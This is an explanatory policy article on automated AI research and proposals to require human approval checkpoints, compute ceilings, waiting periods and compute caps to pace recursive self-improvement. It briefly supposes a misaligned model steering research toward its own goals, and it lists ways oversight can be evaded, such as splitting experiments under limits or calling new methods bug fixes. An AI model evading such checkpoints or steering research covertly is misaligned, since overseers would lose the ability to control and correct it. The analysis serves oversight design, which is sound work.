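# Mandatory human checkpoints in automated AI research as a verifiable international commitment

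## How AI research is being automated, and where the call for human approval began

A human checkpoint is a point in AI research where work must stop until an authorised person approves it. In a mandatory and verifiable version, states would agree to require these approvals in their own laboratories and to accept verification, which would give each state justified confidence that the others were following the rules. As of early December 2026, no state appears to have accepted that duty. The idea is a response to the automation of AI research.

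AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the engineering and research that produce better AI systems. It matters most at the frontier developers, the companies or state projects that build models at or near the highest level of capability. A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Both use compute, the quantity of computation, measured in operations (FLOP) or in chips of a stated type. A model that writes code for the next model is doing inference, so automated research uses compute even when no training run is under way.

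### Who does what in one research cycle

Most of the public figures on the automation of AI research come from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Its *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, relies on internal data, which calls for some caution. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) point out in *When AI Builds AI* that companies may share such information selectively to attract investment. Their report is based on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society.

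A research cycle begins with a question, such as whether a different mix of training data would make the model better at mathematics, or whether a new training method would get the same result with less compute. Toner and colleagues class posing such questions as research scientists' work, along with designing experiments and dividing the available compute among them. People still do most of this work. Anthropic reports that Claude remains well short of the company's staff at deciding which goals are worth pursuing.

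The next step is to write the program that tests the idea, and AI's share of coding has grown sharply. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The company's stock-market filing has since put the share at 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). A Chinese financial brief on the amended filing, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), gives the share as over 90% for September and adds that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

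In June, Anthropic had put the daily multiple at 8 and warned that even 8 almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The 80% and the 90% may not be comparable. The 80% figure, from June, covered only code that went into production, and Anthropic's leaders were already estimating 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code.

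Engineers now mostly direct and review, and even the reviewing is partly automated. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it is added to the codebase, and Anthropic calculates that this tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Human review has still become a bottleneck because people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. This bottleneck is relevant to any proposal to make human approval compulsory.

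Anthropic repeats one test of experimental work with each new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it does not predict how much faster a real training run would go, but the results can be compared directly between models and with the human.

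After an experiment, someone must decide whether to believe the result and what to try next. Anthropic tested how well models make these decisions, using its researchers' working sessions from January to March 2026. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had started on what turned out to be a detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%.

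Anthropic acknowledges that the selection favours the models, since the human's choice had room for improvement in every case. To check whether the judge was biased, the company ran the same test on 127 moments where the researcher's move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. With those two scores, a model would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions had room for improvement (0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) passes 0.5 at *p* ≈ 0.68), which is hard to believe of a working laboratory. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence than the 64% itself.

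The experiments lead up to the main training run, in which the developer commits many chips, often for weeks or months, to the recipe that did best. People make that decision, but models supply much of what goes into the run. They filter training data and grade answers at massive scale, and one company employee told the Georgetown workshop that they had used AI tools to generate around a thousand practice environments for training future models. Models also help fix technical failures. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer asked Claude to investigate, and it found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days.

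Finally, the developer tests the new model, again with other models doing much of the grading, and management decides whether to release it. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often use new models in their own work before any public release. A model that nobody outside the company knows about may therefore be helping to build a successor model, meaning a new model built wholly or partly by an earlier one. A human checkpoint placed only at release would not cover this earlier use.

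### Whole projects

Doing single steps well is different from carrying a project through. In April 2026 Anthropic published its first demonstration of Claude running an open-ended research project from end to end. It gave a problem in AI safety to a group of agents, which are models equipped to act on their own over many steps. The problem was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The floor for the score was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers:

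share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers, working for about a week, recovered roughly 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of compute and 800 cumulative hours, perhaps ten times what two people work in a week. The difference in hours matters less if machine hours are cheap. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

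AI agents do much worse at research when they have no score to optimize. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2026 that gave agents the research questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The human researchers then graded the agents' attempts. The agents could build the apparatus for an experiment but failed badly beyond that, ignoring feedback and persisting with approaches that clearly weren't working.

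Both results fit the picture from the research cycle, in which AI is strong once someone has set the target but weak at choosing it. In September 2026 Anthropic began to publish measures of how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute (*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Claude then "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development. This newer figure also fits the picture, because by Anthropic's own count AI was not yet leading most of the work, even though it wrote nearly all of the code.

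### Good's argument and its modern form

The argument for why it matters whether AI takes over the remaining part of AI research dates to 1965. That year I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow in which "the intelligence of man would be left far behind".

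I. J. Good's argument depends on the machine surpassing people at every intellectual activity. A machine that excels at writing code but cannot tell a good research question from a bad one still needs people to choose the questions. Good also assumed that machines would get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements became harder to find.

The process is now called recursive self-improvement, a term that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised along with the idea of a "seed AI" that starts it. The term now means AI systems designing and building their own successors, each better at the task than the last, with little or no human involvement. Jack Clark of Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), has described a near future in which each version of Claude could build the next. In December 2025, OpenAI said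 the process could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it. Anthropic says that it has not reached recursive self-improvement and that nobody should treat it as inevitable.

Automation is thus a matter of degree, with recursive self-improvement at the far end. Observers disagree about whether automation leads there. According to Toner and colleagues, some see the early stages of Good's feedback loop in what is happening now, while others see ordinary improvements in tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets.

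The two camps disagree mainly about what becomes of the work that people still do. If the feedback loop is real, a small gain in productivity (20%, say) speeds up the research that automates the next set of tasks, and the gain grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and more while human involvement falls towards zero. The more sceptical expectation often rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI does a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

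1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If nine-tenths of the work were automated and became infinitely fast, research would still speed up only tenfold, because the remaining tenth would take as long as before. Progress could also level off because each discovery takes more effort than the last, or people could keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. A human checkpoint would in effect keep one of the slow steps that limit the speedup under Amdahl's law on purpose.

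The workshop did not settle the matter, and Toner and colleagues doubt that more data will settle it in advance. Each side can explain away the other's evidence. One person may see a failure as a fundamental bottleneck, while another sees a software problem that someone will fix next year. Outsiders also see little of the data. Before METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Workshop participants still broadly agreed that explosive scenarios are possible and warrant preparation now.

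### Two worries

One worry is that people will no longer understand how AI systems are made. Researchers already struggle to understand everything that today's models produce. More automation would mean more output, less of it legible to humans, and less time to read it. Companies under competitive pressure would be reluctant to slow down to read it, so dangerous flaws would be harder to find. More speculatively, a misaligned model, one with goals its makers did not intend, could steer the research process toward those goals. Anthropic also raises the possibility that the rare misbehaviour of present models compounds as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood.

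The other worry is that if capabilities improve much faster, executives, legislators and the public will have less time to notice and act on a new danger, such as AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The gap between what companies use internally and what outsiders can see may also widen. Anthropic thinks more time would probably be good, and says it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

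Requiring human approval addresses the worry about speed more reliably than the worry about people losing sight of the process. A compulsory signature slows the work and gives people some time, even if the signer understands none of it. It helps people keep sight of the process only if the signer can follow what they are approving, and the review bottleneck at Anthropic suggests that this is already hard.

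### The Beijing red line

The Georgetown workshop did not settle on any strong recommendations, and its participants were most interested in transparency. The call for human approval predates the workshop. On 10 and 11 March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao were among those who signed the resulting statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

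IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits. The first rules out any AI system that could "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". An explanatory note extends this to creating "new AI systems of similar or greater abilities", so the limit covers successor models as well as systems that alter themselves. The other four concern seeking power, helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks and deceiving regulators. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to the organisers' account in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Neither the statement nor the officials' response was binding on any government.

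The sentence is clear enough as a principle, but it lacks most of what a rule needs, starting with a definite statement of what it forbids. The wording concerns what a system is *able* to do. Under a literal reading, a developer would breach it by building a model capable of unapproved self-improvement, even if the model never improved itself without approval. A human checkpoint governs conduct instead, allowing any level of capability provided the work stops until someone approves it. A capability ban and an approval duty would need quite different tests, and the signatories did not choose between them.

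"Approval" is just as vague. The statement does not specify who may give it, what they must know first, or how much work one approval can cover. A manager could approve each experiment, each training run, or a full year of work by the laboratory's agents in a single approval, and all of these would be explicit. "Assistance" seems to require that people also take part in the work, but the statement does not specify how much. Anthropic's engineers, who direct and review while Claude writes nine-tenths of the code, surely assist today. It is unclear whether they would still be assisting if Claude wrote 99% of the code and an automatic reviewer read the changes.

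There is also no measure of "similar or greater abilities". The line presumably doesn't cover a large model training a small, specialised one. It is harder to say whether it covers training a model that is slightly weaker than its maker in general but much better at AI research, and that case is probably more important.

The signatories sketched how enforcement might begin. They wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain measurable thresholds, and they wanted access to global markets to depend on national rules that pass an international audit. They gave no numbers for the thresholds, and a government could register a training run without approving it. The next dialogue, in Venice that September, concentrated on enforcement mechanisms, according to its organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024).

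A year later, a wider campaign adopted a looser version of the Beijing wording. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society's *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) lists AI systems capable of "significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" as one example of a possible prohibition. This version drops the reference to human "assistance" and adds "significantly" without saying how to measure it. The organisers asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026, but they endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

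## Where human decisions could be placed in the research process

The Beijing red line calls for explicit human approval but does not specify how much work one approval can cover. That depends mostly on where the work has to stop for approval. A law could require a human checkpoint before every command an AI agent runs, or only before the launch of a finished model, and there are several workable points in between.

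### Seven places to stop

The table runs from the smallest units of work to the largest. The deciders listed are the people who would most naturally handle each kind of request, though a treaty could name others, including foreign inspectors.

| Where work stops | What the reviewer receives | Who would decide | What waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent action | One command and its stated purpose | An engineer on shift | That agent |
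| Each code change | The altered lines and their test results | An engineer on the team | That change; other work goes on |
| Each experiment above a compute limit | The question, the code and the chips needed | A research lead | The experiment |
| Each change to training methods or tests | A written case with small-scale evidence | Senior researchers, some from outside the team | The change; the old method stays in use |
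| Each large training run | Training code, data and a compute estimate | Management, an inspector or both | The main run and the chips reserved for it |
| Each successor model | Test results and a record of how the model came about | Management with a regulator or outside panel | Any research use of the new model |
| Each internal or public release | Test results, safeguards and the intended users | Management, perhaps with a regulator | Access for staff or customers |

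Requiring human approval for every action gives the closest control but would overwhelm the reviewers. If a laboratory runs 1,000 agents and each takes one action a minute, day and night, they take 1.44 million actions a day. Reviewing each action for ten seconds would take 500 people working eight-hour shifts. Even if they judged every action correctly, they could miss the purpose of the work, because a few hundred harmless commands can add up to a new training method.

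Reviewing code changes reduces the number of human decisions, and software companies already do it. But Anthropic's engineers cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. Some important changes also involve hardly any code. An agent can swap one dataset for another, or let a model work ten times longer on each problem, by changing a line of settings from which a reviewer can learn very little.

An outsider can check a compute limit on experiments by counting chips, without understanding the research. But developers could stay under the limit by splitting a large experiment into small ones, so the rule would have to add up related experiments, and someone would have to decide which ones are related. A limit aimed at large experiments would also miss plenty of valuable research that is cheap. The agents in Anthropic's April demonstration, for example, needed only about $18,000 of compute.

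A human checkpoint on training methods and tests requires review of important changes, regardless of their cost. Tests are included because a weakened test can make a dangerous model look safe. The checkpoint's weakness is that it relies on how teams describe their changes. A team avoids review if it calls a new method a bug fix, sincerely or not, or if it reaches the same result through many small adjustments.

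Large training runs are easier to define and detect because they occupy many chips for weeks or months. They also come late enough in the research cycle that there are few to review. But checkpoints on these runs would miss all the progress that doesn't require them, and there is a lot of it.

If the checkpoint is placed at each successor model, the reviewer can examine the finished product. But it is hard to say when one model ends and the next begins, since a developer that improves its model a little every week may never announce a successor. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a related rule should apply to a family of models as soon as any saved version is substantially more capable than the last model to clear it. Someone still has to measure whether the difference is substantial. A refusal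 at this stage also comes late, because the developer keeps the methods and data that produced the model.

The coarsest place for a human checkpoint is a model's release. A checkpoint before internal release, instead of public release, would cover the research that staff do with an unreleased model. It would also apply to models that the developer had bought or downloaded instead of building. At either point, reviewers would have no say over the research itself.

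### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience design

A law could require human decisions at more than one of these points. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, proposed such a combination in December 2026. In *How to govern self-improving AI*, Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026) argue that a moratorium would work only if every leading developer in every major jurisdiction joined it and a verification system were in place. They do not expect such an agreement, so they designed rules for a world in which AI systems keep taking over more of the research.

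Before AI agents start on a project, human researchers would sort the actions they expect into tiers by risk. Routine work would then go ahead at full speed. Anything harder to reverse would need a written case and a human signature, such as a change to the next model's training process or to the evaluations used to assess it. A person would also have to sign before any human or AI created or promoted a successor model. Promotion presumably means replacing the current model with the newly trained one, in which case a single generation could need two signatures.

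Automated monitors could halt the work at any moment, but only a person on an independent external review panel could restart it. The panel would report to a government body and could bypass the company's board to do so.

Placing human decisions according to how hard a change is to reverse catches changes that a compute limit would miss. For example, rewriting the test that a new model must pass may take a few minutes on one chip, and several generations of models could pass the wrong test before anyone noticed.

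This design depends heavily on people sorting actions correctly. If someone wrongly marks an action as routine, agents may repeat it thousands of times without a person checking it again. The operations a project will need are also hard to list in advance. Because the design allows only operations that people have already approved, an agent that finds an unexpected approach in the third week of a project would have to wait for people to sort it. Researchers who dislike waiting will be tempted to define the routine tier broadly.

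The rule on restarting looks like the best part of the design. A halted run costs the company money every hour, which makes its managers poor judges of whether to resume. The same pressure would affect any employee who signs a case for changing the training process, which is a good argument for giving outsiders a say in those changes too.

The design is not enough for an international commitment because the panel answers to its own country's government, and a rival state has little reason to trust that government's assurances. China would want people it had chosen, or helped to choose, in an American laboratory's chain of approval, and the United States would want the same in China.

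### One successor model, three signatures

A hypothetical developer's current model, A, does most of the research towards a successor, B. The law in this example requires human approval before any change to training methods or tests, before any training run above a certain size, and before a new model does any research work.

In January, copies of A run several thousand small experiments, none of which needs approval. One finds a new way of scoring practice problems that makes small models much better at planning long projects. Adopting it means changing the training process, so the developer's researchers submit a written case with the small-scale results and a list of possible problems. The reviewers notice that A wrote both the scoring method and the test. They ask for a second test written by people, and approve the change after nine days. Meanwhile, A continues other experiments under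 the old scoring, so the laboratory loses little.

In March the developer applies to start the main training run. The reviewers get the training code, a description of the data and an estimate of the compute. The developer uses the chips to serve customers during the review. The reviewers approve the run and list small repairs that A may make without asking. In the third week the run starts to fail, and A proposes a repair that is not on the list. Thousands of chips stand idle until a reviewer answers the developer's call, so the developer will ask for a longer list next time.

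B is ready by May. The developer can test it but not use it for research, so A continues working. The reviewers compare B's test results with what the developer predicted in March, find one unexpected result, ask for more tests, and sign off in June. Copies of B then start work on the next model.

People have made three decisions in about five months, and B could not have taken over without them. But A also became a better researcher in that time, because the developer gave it four times as many chips, let it reason for longer about each problem and connected it to a searchable record of past experiments. A's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, stayed the same, so none of this counted as a change to training, a training run or a new model.

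If the reviewers had refused B in June, the developer would still have had the new scoring method and the data. It could have used them to train a smaller model without asking, but it would have needed a new signature before that model did any research.

### Ceilings on compute, and what they miss

Some proposals control the pace with a number, so that nobody has to judge whether a particular piece of work is safe. The strict case is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Its authors, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The rules for a training run depend on its compute:

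- Up to 10^22 FLOP, a developer needs no approval.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run beforehand and give the coalition's technical body access to the code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China, both physically present at the site, must approve it in writing.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the treaty prohibits the run.
- For further training of models that already exist, the prohibition starts at 10^23 FLOP.

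A run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025. The ceiling is low compared with what existing models have used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The technical body could still authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

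The middle band is itself a demanding human checkpoint. Either inspector can refuse a run or require changes to it. The technical body approves in advance small modifications that the developer may make during the run, and it can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. The approved modifications are like the list of repairs in the imaginary case. A state that rejected the ceiling could still adopt this arrangement for runs of any size.

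Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do. Nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use compute as a stand-in. It is an imperfect one, because the same compute buys more every year. They cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. A run of *C* FLOP carried out *t* years from now would then match a run with today's methods of

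*C* × 3^*t*

If the compute needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, then after two years a run at the 10^24 FLOP ceiling would do what takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. After a little over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), a run of 10^22 FLOP, small enough to need no approval, would match a 10^24 FLOP run today. By then, the 16 chips would do in a week what now takes them about two years.

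Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The threefold annual trend also dates from a time when people did most of the research, so heavy automation could make it steeper. Better data can also produce a much stronger model from a run of the same size, for example when the model learns from well-chosen problems with reliable answers.

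A limit on training does not cover added inference. The draft defines a training run as computation that optimises a model's parameters, and a developer changes no parameters by letting a finished model reason for longer or running more copies of it. Scher and colleagues accept that once a model can do much of AI development by itself, governments will have to control inference as well as training, which would take more invasive measures. They wanted to halt before such a model existed. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so the time for that has at least partly passed.

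Because of these gaps, the draft also bans research on algorithms and training methods that would make general-purpose models more capable. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but consider this one unavoidable, since capabilities would otherwise keep rising through whichever input the treaty left unrestricted. To support the ban, they would allow runs in the middle band to use only methods on a permitted list, so an unlisted method in the code would be evidence of forbidden research. The ban would end much of the work that human checkpoints would let continue under supervision.

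OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a limit on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would agree not to go below a certain level until people could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Unlike a compute ceiling, this limit would cover gains from better algorithms and data in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

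The gaps Pachocki lists include advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing figures between laboratories. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game the measure. They work with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, and think the idea is good but weaker than other ways of slowing down.

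### Waiting periods and compute shares

A minimum interval limits time instead of quantity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) describe the mechanism as a wait of 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it for AI research inside the company.

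annawang gives the idea a form that an auditor could check. The developer files a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with the auditor, and may use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed, ten at first and possibly rising to ninety. In an emergency, such as another model already causing damage, the auditor could allow earlier use for that purpose alone.

Developers may continue training during the wait, so the rule delays only the use of each generation. annawang considered blocking training as well, but that would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Algorithmic improvements would also accumulate unused and could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed.

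The main weakness is that the laboratory's agents continue their research with the previous model, which, as Gould and Bostock point out, is only slightly behind. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) would widen the gap between the newest model and those doing research by allowing AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Under a stricter variant, which elifland and romeo (2026) call a freeze in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, no model above a set level of capability may do AI research.

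A human checkpoint requires someone to decide, but a hurried reviewer can sign on the first day. A waiting period guarantees time for review without obliging anyone to use it well. A law could require both by setting a minimum number of days before the signature becomes valid.

The remaining option is to ration the compute that goes into research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute that it may spend on making models more capable, with 15% as the main example. The cap covers experiments, data generation, training, and the inference that supports them. Including that inference is its main advantage over a ceiling on training runs. In the imaginary case, the extra chips for A would have counted against the developer's allowance.

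However, if the company doubles its total compute, a 15% cap allows twice as much research, and better algorithms get more out of each chip within the cap.

It also matters which uses lose compute. Lifland and colleagues suggest reserving, for example, 70% of a company's compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for everything else. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%.

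Requiring only a minimum share of compute for safety research might not slow capability progress. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how a developer divides its compute. In the model, moving compute to safety from capability research delays new capabilities, but moving it from serving customers does not change when they arrive. IFP, an American think tank, describes a version of pacing in which compute and talent would shift towards safety research or wider use of existing AI once a threshold was crossed. It accepts that capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

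Both elifland and romeo think a cap is about as good as a rule on which models may do research, or slightly better, and that having both would be best if politics allowed. The cap would slow research immediately, but they expect the rule on models to do more in the long term.

A cap would still require human judgement, because someone would have to decide, project by project, whether the work makes models more capable. This is close to the judgement that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience asks of the researchers who sort actions into tiers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a fuller version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that capability research is hard to define precisely, and they would use a mixture of AI and people to classify each job. They worry most about failures such as mislabelled work and research on computers missing from the company's own count, both of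 which can happen without deliberate deception.

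## What makes a human approval more than a formality

A law can specify exactly where work must stop for human approval and still achieve nothing if the person in charge signs every request unread. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported a similar case in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). Doctors at the health insurer Cigna formally decided each claim that a computer system flagged. Over two months, ProPublica reported, they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the article.

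### Five conditions and how to observe them

An approval is more than a formality if the reviewer could have refused and had a fair chance of noticing a reason to. That requires relevant information, enough time, the competence to use both, the power to refuse, and no stake in approving. Meeting one condition doesn't make up for missing another. An independent panel with a month for its review cannot judge a training method it doesn't understand, and an engineer who understands the method may still approve it if a bonus depends on the launch.

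Outsiders cannot see what a reviewer was thinking, so each condition needs a stand-in that leaves a trace.

| Condition | What an outsider could observe | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Whether the file held the code, the results and the failed experiments, and which parts the reviewer opened | A complete file may be too long to read |
| Time | Minutes per decision, and decisions per reviewer per day | A long review may be an idle one |
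| Competence | Whether the reviewer can explain the change when questioned later, without AI help | Fluent talkers do well |
| Power to refuse | The refusal rate, and how often managers overturned a refusal | Good requests also produce few refusals |
| No stake in approval | Who pays, promotes and can dismiss the reviewer, and whether the reviewer holds shares | Loyalty to colleagues leaves no paper trail |

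The time spent on each decision is the easiest measure to record, and a short time is more informative than a long one. If a reviewer approves a long change in twenty seconds, nobody read it, but an hour shows very little about whether the reviewer did.

A high refusal rate does not by itself show that reviewers are independent. Cigna's doctors refused a great many claims, but the computer had pointed them towards refusal. A better measure is how often reviewers depart from the recommendation they are given, including when they approve with conditions or demand more evidence, like the second test that the reviewers wanted in the imaginary case of models A and B.

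Questioning the reviewer afterwards is probably the best single check, because it tests whether they had enough information, time and competence, but it is demanding. An employee quoted by Anthropic, who was directing the work, describes days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A reviewer who sees the work only at the end starts out knowing less about it than the person who directed it.

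### How much people can review

The number of reviewers a rule needs is easy to estimate. If a laboratory makes *N* changes a day, each takes *m* minutes to review, and a reviewer can concentrate for *h* hours a day, the laboratory needs

reviewers = *N* × *m* / (60 × *h*)

Reviewing a thousand changes a day at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or about 42 reviewers working six hours each. AI agents also work at weekends, so covering all seven days takes nearly 60 reviewers, which a large company could afford.

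But *N* grows. In the spring of 2026, code per engineer at Anthropic was 8 times its 2024 level, and by the third quarter the reported multiple was above 45. Lines of code are not the same as changes, but if changes grew at the same rate, the company would need 333 reviewers and then 1,875, up from 42. If it kept 42 reviewers, the time for each change would fall from 15 minutes to under two, and then to 20 seconds, even if nobody decided to abandon proper review.

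Other software producers face similar growth. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, received about a billion code submissions in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to Anthropic.

Code is only part of what automated researchers produce. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates that 10,000 agents, each generating about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) a second, would together produce roughly 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand people reading at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week get through about 10^8 words a day, so the agents would produce about 10,000 times more than they could read. If the number of agents grew in line with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been multiplying by 3.3 a year, that factor would reach about a million after four years. These figures overstate output by assuming that the agents are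 almost never idle, but a laboratory with a hundredth of the output would still produce about 100 times more than a thousand people could read.

One response is to require fewer, larger decisions. The imaginary developer needed three approvals in five months, or about seven a year. Ten reviewers working six hours a day could spend about 2,000 hours on each, which is plenty of time to read the main code, question the researchers and repeat the important tests. They would still read only about one word in a million of what Lermen's 10,000 agents wrote between decisions. Review can work without reading everything, just as a building inspector doesn't watch every brick being laid. But someone or something has to select what the reviewers see, and at this volume it will mostly be an AI system writing summaries, so requiring fewer, larger decisions reduces the need for AI help without removing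 it.

Some of the measures in the table are also weaker when reviewers see only a few large decisions. A reviewer who would refuse one request in five on average has about a 21% chance (0.8^7) of refusing none of seven, so a year without refusals proves little. A thousand decisions a day would produce excellent statistics, but the reviews would be worthless. With seven a year, an outsider has to examine the individual decisions by reading the file and questioning the reviewers.

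### What AI can take over from reviewers

The most practical example of AI help is Anthropic's automated code reviewer. It would have caught a third of past bugs, which skilled engineers had missed, so it adds something to human review, but it would have missed the other two-thirds. Bugs are also relatively easy to judge, because the program eventually fails. A laboratory's decision to adopt a new training method is harder to judge, because a failure may not appear until much later.

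*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this less tidy kind of judgement. Ten AI safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. They then spent an hour discussing their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

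The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher strongly preferred one. Other researchers' scores supported that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

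Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of agents' work, but both scored near chance here.

The failures Baig and colleagues found are a problem for anyone planning to use a model as a reviewer. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave proposals too much credit for answering the question the models had been shown, despite instructions not to concentrate on that. A reviewer deciding whether to approve a project needs to judge whether it is the right project, so a model that mainly checks whether the document answers the brief will be of limited use.

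The human results are just as relevant to a human checkpoint. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues from the other pair on 53% of comparisons between proposals written for the same question, hardly better than chance. Discussion alone did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only on comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total. The 77% figure comes from a further selection of clear cases.

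So one expert's verdict after six minutes is a poor predictor of another's. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion, which seems right for the human scores. That is also a reason to give real reviewers much more time. A rule could also require reviewers to state their confidence, and treat anything short of "strong" as a request for more evidence.

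Approving a request is harder in one respect than the main TASTE test, because the reviewer usually has nothing to compare the request with. Fable 5 scored 58% when it had to rate proposals one at a time. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), models' judgements of research hypotheses matched scientists' preferences better when the models had to choose the better of two, with no ties allowed. Asking a developer to submit a serious alternative alongside its preferred plan might therefore help both human and AI reviewers.

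Models do much better when they can try things out and measure the results. In Anthropic's April demonstration, agents far outdid two human researchers on a problem that people had set, with a scoring system that people had also set. This suggests that a model reviewing a developer's work could repeat the small-scale experiments and look for conditions under which the result disappears, and a person could then examine what it found. Asking the same model for a yes or no would rely on the kind of judgement that TASTE found weak.

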